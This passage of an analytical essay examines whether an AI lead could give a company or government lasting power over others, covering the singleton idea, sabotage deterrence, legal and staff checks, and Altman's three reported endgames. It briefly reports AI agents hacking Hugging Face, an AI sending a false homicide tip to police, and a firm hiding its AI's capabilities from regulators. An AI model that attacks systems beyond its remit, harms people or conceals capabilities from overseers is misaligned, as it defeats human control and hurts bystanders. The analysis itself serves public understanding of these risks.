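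If AI follows this pattern, a country that keeps the best model locked away will gain less than one that has a slightly worse model in every hospital and factory. A ruler who wanted economic power would have to let many people use the technology, including some of his opponents. But Ding is explaining how countries rise over decades, and his cases don't show how much damage someone with a lead in hacking could do in a few months.

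In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that the "singleton", the idea that AI's final form is one large, closed, proprietary model, has failed as a technical claim. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, when Amodei had projected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less initial compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and got better results through later training. Grogan thinks capability increasingly comes from combining models with tools and other software, which many firms can do.

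This is good evidence that one company will find it hard to keep a lead, but weaker evidence about power over other people. The $6 million covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Grogan finished his paper in March 2026, a month before AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever in closed models' hacking skills. Bostrom also uses the word "singleton", but he means a world in which one decision-maker has the final say. That decision-maker could use many models or none, so the failure of the one-model business plan doesn't rule out such a world.

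Grogan himself expects power to concentrate in governments. He argues that states bring every strategically important technology under their authority, and that a classified branch of AI will develop capabilities the public can't see or measure. That prediction should alarm anyone who takes comfort in his account of the companies.

### How fast conversion could be

Bostrom's side can answer that most of the delays Narayanan, Kapoor and Ding describe come from retraining people and reorganizing their work, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for its victim to adopt anything. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents took about three days, so *K* can be very short for this kind of action.

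However, breaking into a company does not by itself give the attacker power over the people who run it. Nobody had to obey OpenAI after the attack, and Hugging Face defended itself with someone else's model and then told the public. To get lasting power from hacking, an attacker would have to keep control of something its victims couldn't quickly repair or do without, such as a power grid. It would also have to tell them what it wanted, which would give them a reason to unite against it.

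Money is an easier case, since AI companies are plainly converting capability into wealth. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. At a hypothetical valuation of $2 trillion, those shares would be worth $100 billion, more than the endowment of the Gates Foundation. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, and Musk has promised every American child a share in SpaceX. VandeHei and Allen write that no American industrialists have had such sweeping power to shape society since the robber barons.

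The comparison with Standard Oil supports both sides. John D. Rockefeller's company controlled most American oil refining, and the government won its case against it, but only after years of lawsuits and legislation did the Supreme Court order the company's break-up in 1911. The federal case alone took about four and a half years. That was soon enough to deal with an oil company, but it would be much too slow for an AI lead measured in months.

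### Who could stop it

A company and a head of state would face different opponents:

| Possible opponent | Against a company | Against a head of state |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's own people | Staff can leave together, as OpenAI's threatened to in 2023. | Soldiers and officials can refuse orders or carry them out slowly. |
| The rest of the government | Can order a shutdown within hours. | Can resist, if legislators and officials still have the means. |
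| Courts | Can break up a monopoly, usually after years. | Can forbid an action, but rely on officials to enforce the ruling. |
| Rival developers | Can sell an equivalent, once they have one. | Can do so only while the state lets them operate. |
| Foreign states | Can sabotage its data centres. | Can do the same, at a greater risk of war. |

Staff may have restrained OpenAI on another occasion. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* relays a New Yorker report that OpenAI's executives liked the idea of playing world powers off against one another and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. OpenAI disputes that account.

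The best evidence from 2026 about companies is the June order. Anthropic had two of the most capable models in the world, the people who built them and a strong legal argument, yet it switched both models off within hours of receiving a letter. It had nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage over the US government. But a company with much more capable AI might comply less readily, and if it had hidden what its AI could do, nobody would know there was a reason to send a letter.

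Officials don't always want to use this power. VandeHei and Allen describe the federal government as largely hands-off and the industry's rules as voluntary. But after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". 龙 reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* that Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt a laboratory's training or use of a model. It would apply where AI might cause over $1 billion in losses or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Such a law would shorten *S* for companies, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a president who controlled the Commerce Department.

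### Deterrence by sabotage

Foreign governments have their own reasons to intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it, a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival could start with covert hacking to spoil a training run and go as far as bombing a data centre. It would have reason to act whether or not the project's owner could control the resulting AI, because the owner might use a controllable AI against the rival, and an uncontrollable one might endanger everyone.

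Suppose that a rival thinks there is a probability *p* that the project will leave it at the owner's mercy, values that loss at *D*, and expects sabotage to cost *C*, including the risk of war. Sabotage is worth it if it works and

*p* × *D* > *C*.

If *D* is 100 and *C* is 5, a 10% chance of domination justifies an attack and a 2% chance doesn't. The rival therefore needs a good estimate of *p*, the chance of domination, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or running video recommendations. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack that it will almost certainly notice, whereas here it has to act before the project succeeds. To make mistakes less likely, the paper recommends that states agree on how far each kind of response may go, let one another see into their data centres, and build data centres far from cities.

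Sabotage may also only cause a delay. In 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Destroyed chips would be harder to replace, but if training had finished, the owner could run a stored copy of the weights on whatever chips it had left. Sabotage by foreign states would do little to protect citizens whose own government used AI against them, since other countries have rarely gone to war to stop a coup.

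### A bomb, a power supply or a workforce

People on each side tend to compare AI with whatever supports their conclusion. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI with nuclear weapons and argues that the comparison with electricity leaves out national security. Ding and Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, compared it with electricity in a 2023 article on how general-purpose technologies change armies, and concluded that the effects tend to be broad and slow.

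| Model | What it gets right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A few states control scarce inputs, and a new capability can frighten rivals into acting. | A bomb destroys things and does nothing else. Nobody can copy one by downloading a file. |
| Electricity | It is useful for almost everything, and people need time to learn how to use it. | A power station doesn't design better power stations or choose which requests to refuse. |
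| A skilled workforce | More workers get more done, and a ruler needs somebody to do the work. | AI workers can't resign, their owner can copy them, and all the copies may share a fault. |

The history of nuclear weapons offers mixed support for fears of domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it control over its main rival, the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in those years. Bostrom thinks the United States might have been able to use its monopoly to create some kind of world government, by threats or negotiation. He suggests that human leaders may pass up such a chance because of caution, moral objections or disagreement among themselves. But the United States also had few bombs at first and a war-weary public.

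Electricity shows how long conversion can take. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't get half their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. AI may spread faster, since a business can rent it without wiring the building. By June, some businesses already relied on Anthropic's newest models in production.

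The workforce comparison seems the most useful for understanding power over people, because it draws attention to consent. Human workers can strike, leak information, vote and leave, and those options are much of what stops a ruler or an employer from doing as he likes. The comparison also explains why chips matter so much, since each additional AI worker needs chips to run. But it makes AI look more independent of its owner than a resource would be, and someone who takes it too literally may expect AI workers to object to a coup because human workers would.

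### Altman's three futures

In mid-October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the race to build advanced AI might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* first reported this and describes them as proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. It relies on unnamed sources, and most of the details below come from other outlets' summaries of it.

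The first is an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would audit the most powerful systems before release and oversee the world's use of compute, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). Altman reportedly favours this option, and he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed something similar in 2023. As quoted in Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, OpenAI wrote then that the agency should be able to require audits, inspect systems and restrict how widely developers deploy them.

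Altman called the second the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis. The leading laboratories would merge or work under one organization, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, and that organization would supply models to the participating countries. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", one developer is first to build AI that improves itself, becomes enormously rich, and uses its wealth to deny everyone else compute or, in Altman's words, to "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the processors used for AI). The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He reportedly included it for completeness.

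The name is a little unfair, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, wasn't recommending a monopoly. He used burning all the GPUs as an example of what a responsible actor might have to do to stop others from building dangerous AI, and in 2023 he called for a halt to frontier development. Inc. Russia reports that some OpenAI employees took the name as a jab at Anthropic, because of Yudkowsky's connections there.

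Each future would distribute the powers differently. Some entries below are inferences, since the reports give few details:

| Power | International agency | Joint project | One dominant developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Each laboratory keeps its own weights. | The joint organization holds them. | The developer has its weights. Others may have files but no chips to run them on. |
| Access | Customers of each laboratory, once a model passes its audit | Participating countries | Whomever the developer chooses |
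| Exclusion | The agency could keep everyone below a limit, with states' help. | The members, against countries outside | The developer, against everyone |
| Shut-off power | The agency could block a release. States would have to enforce it. | The joint organization | The developer, over its own models and other people's machines |
| Direction | Each laboratory, within the agency's rules | Whoever governs the organization | The developer, if its AI obeys |
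| Power over others | Mostly the states that run the agency | The members, especially the strongest | The developer |

The third future is a short version of the five-premise argument. In it, a company turns a temporary lead into a lasting one by cutting off its rivals' compute. The reports don't explain how it would do this. It could try to buy all the new chips, but governments could block the sales. If it disabled chips that others already owned, it would be attacking some of the richest companies in the world and probably several states, so the scenario is incomplete without a reason why nobody would stop it.

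The agency would need some of the same power. The real IAEA can report a violation but can't close a reactor. The UN Security Council, where five nuclear powers have vetoes, decides what to do next. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. To stop an unwilling state, an AI agency would need a way to take away that state's compute. The governments that controlled the agency would then hold a power that Altman called terrible in the hands of one firm. They might use it more fairly than one firm would, especially if no single government could use it alone.

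A joint project would end the race between its members, but one organization would then hold the best models and employ most of the people able to check them. The comparison with CERN also makes the project sound more open than it would be, because CERN publishes its results for anyone to read, while the project Altman describes would supply models to participating countries. Countries outside the project might see it as no different from a single dominant developer.

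OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are already setting up a more modest body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Infobae calls it a reduced version of the joint project, but it looks more like a private version of the agency, because it would set standards for laboratories that stay separate. Meta and Nvidia object that the body, which is meant to restrain the leading companies, would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

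Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI would decide within a year which future to support, and that it could not yield any advantage to its rivals in the meantime. Infobae notes that OpenAI's Stargate project is meant to secure 10 gigawatts of computing capacity at a cost of $500 billion. Sastry and colleagues give a figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100 chips. At that rate, leaving cooling aside, 10 gigawatts would power about 8 million H100s, half of what Epoch AI estimates was running worldwide at the end of 2025.
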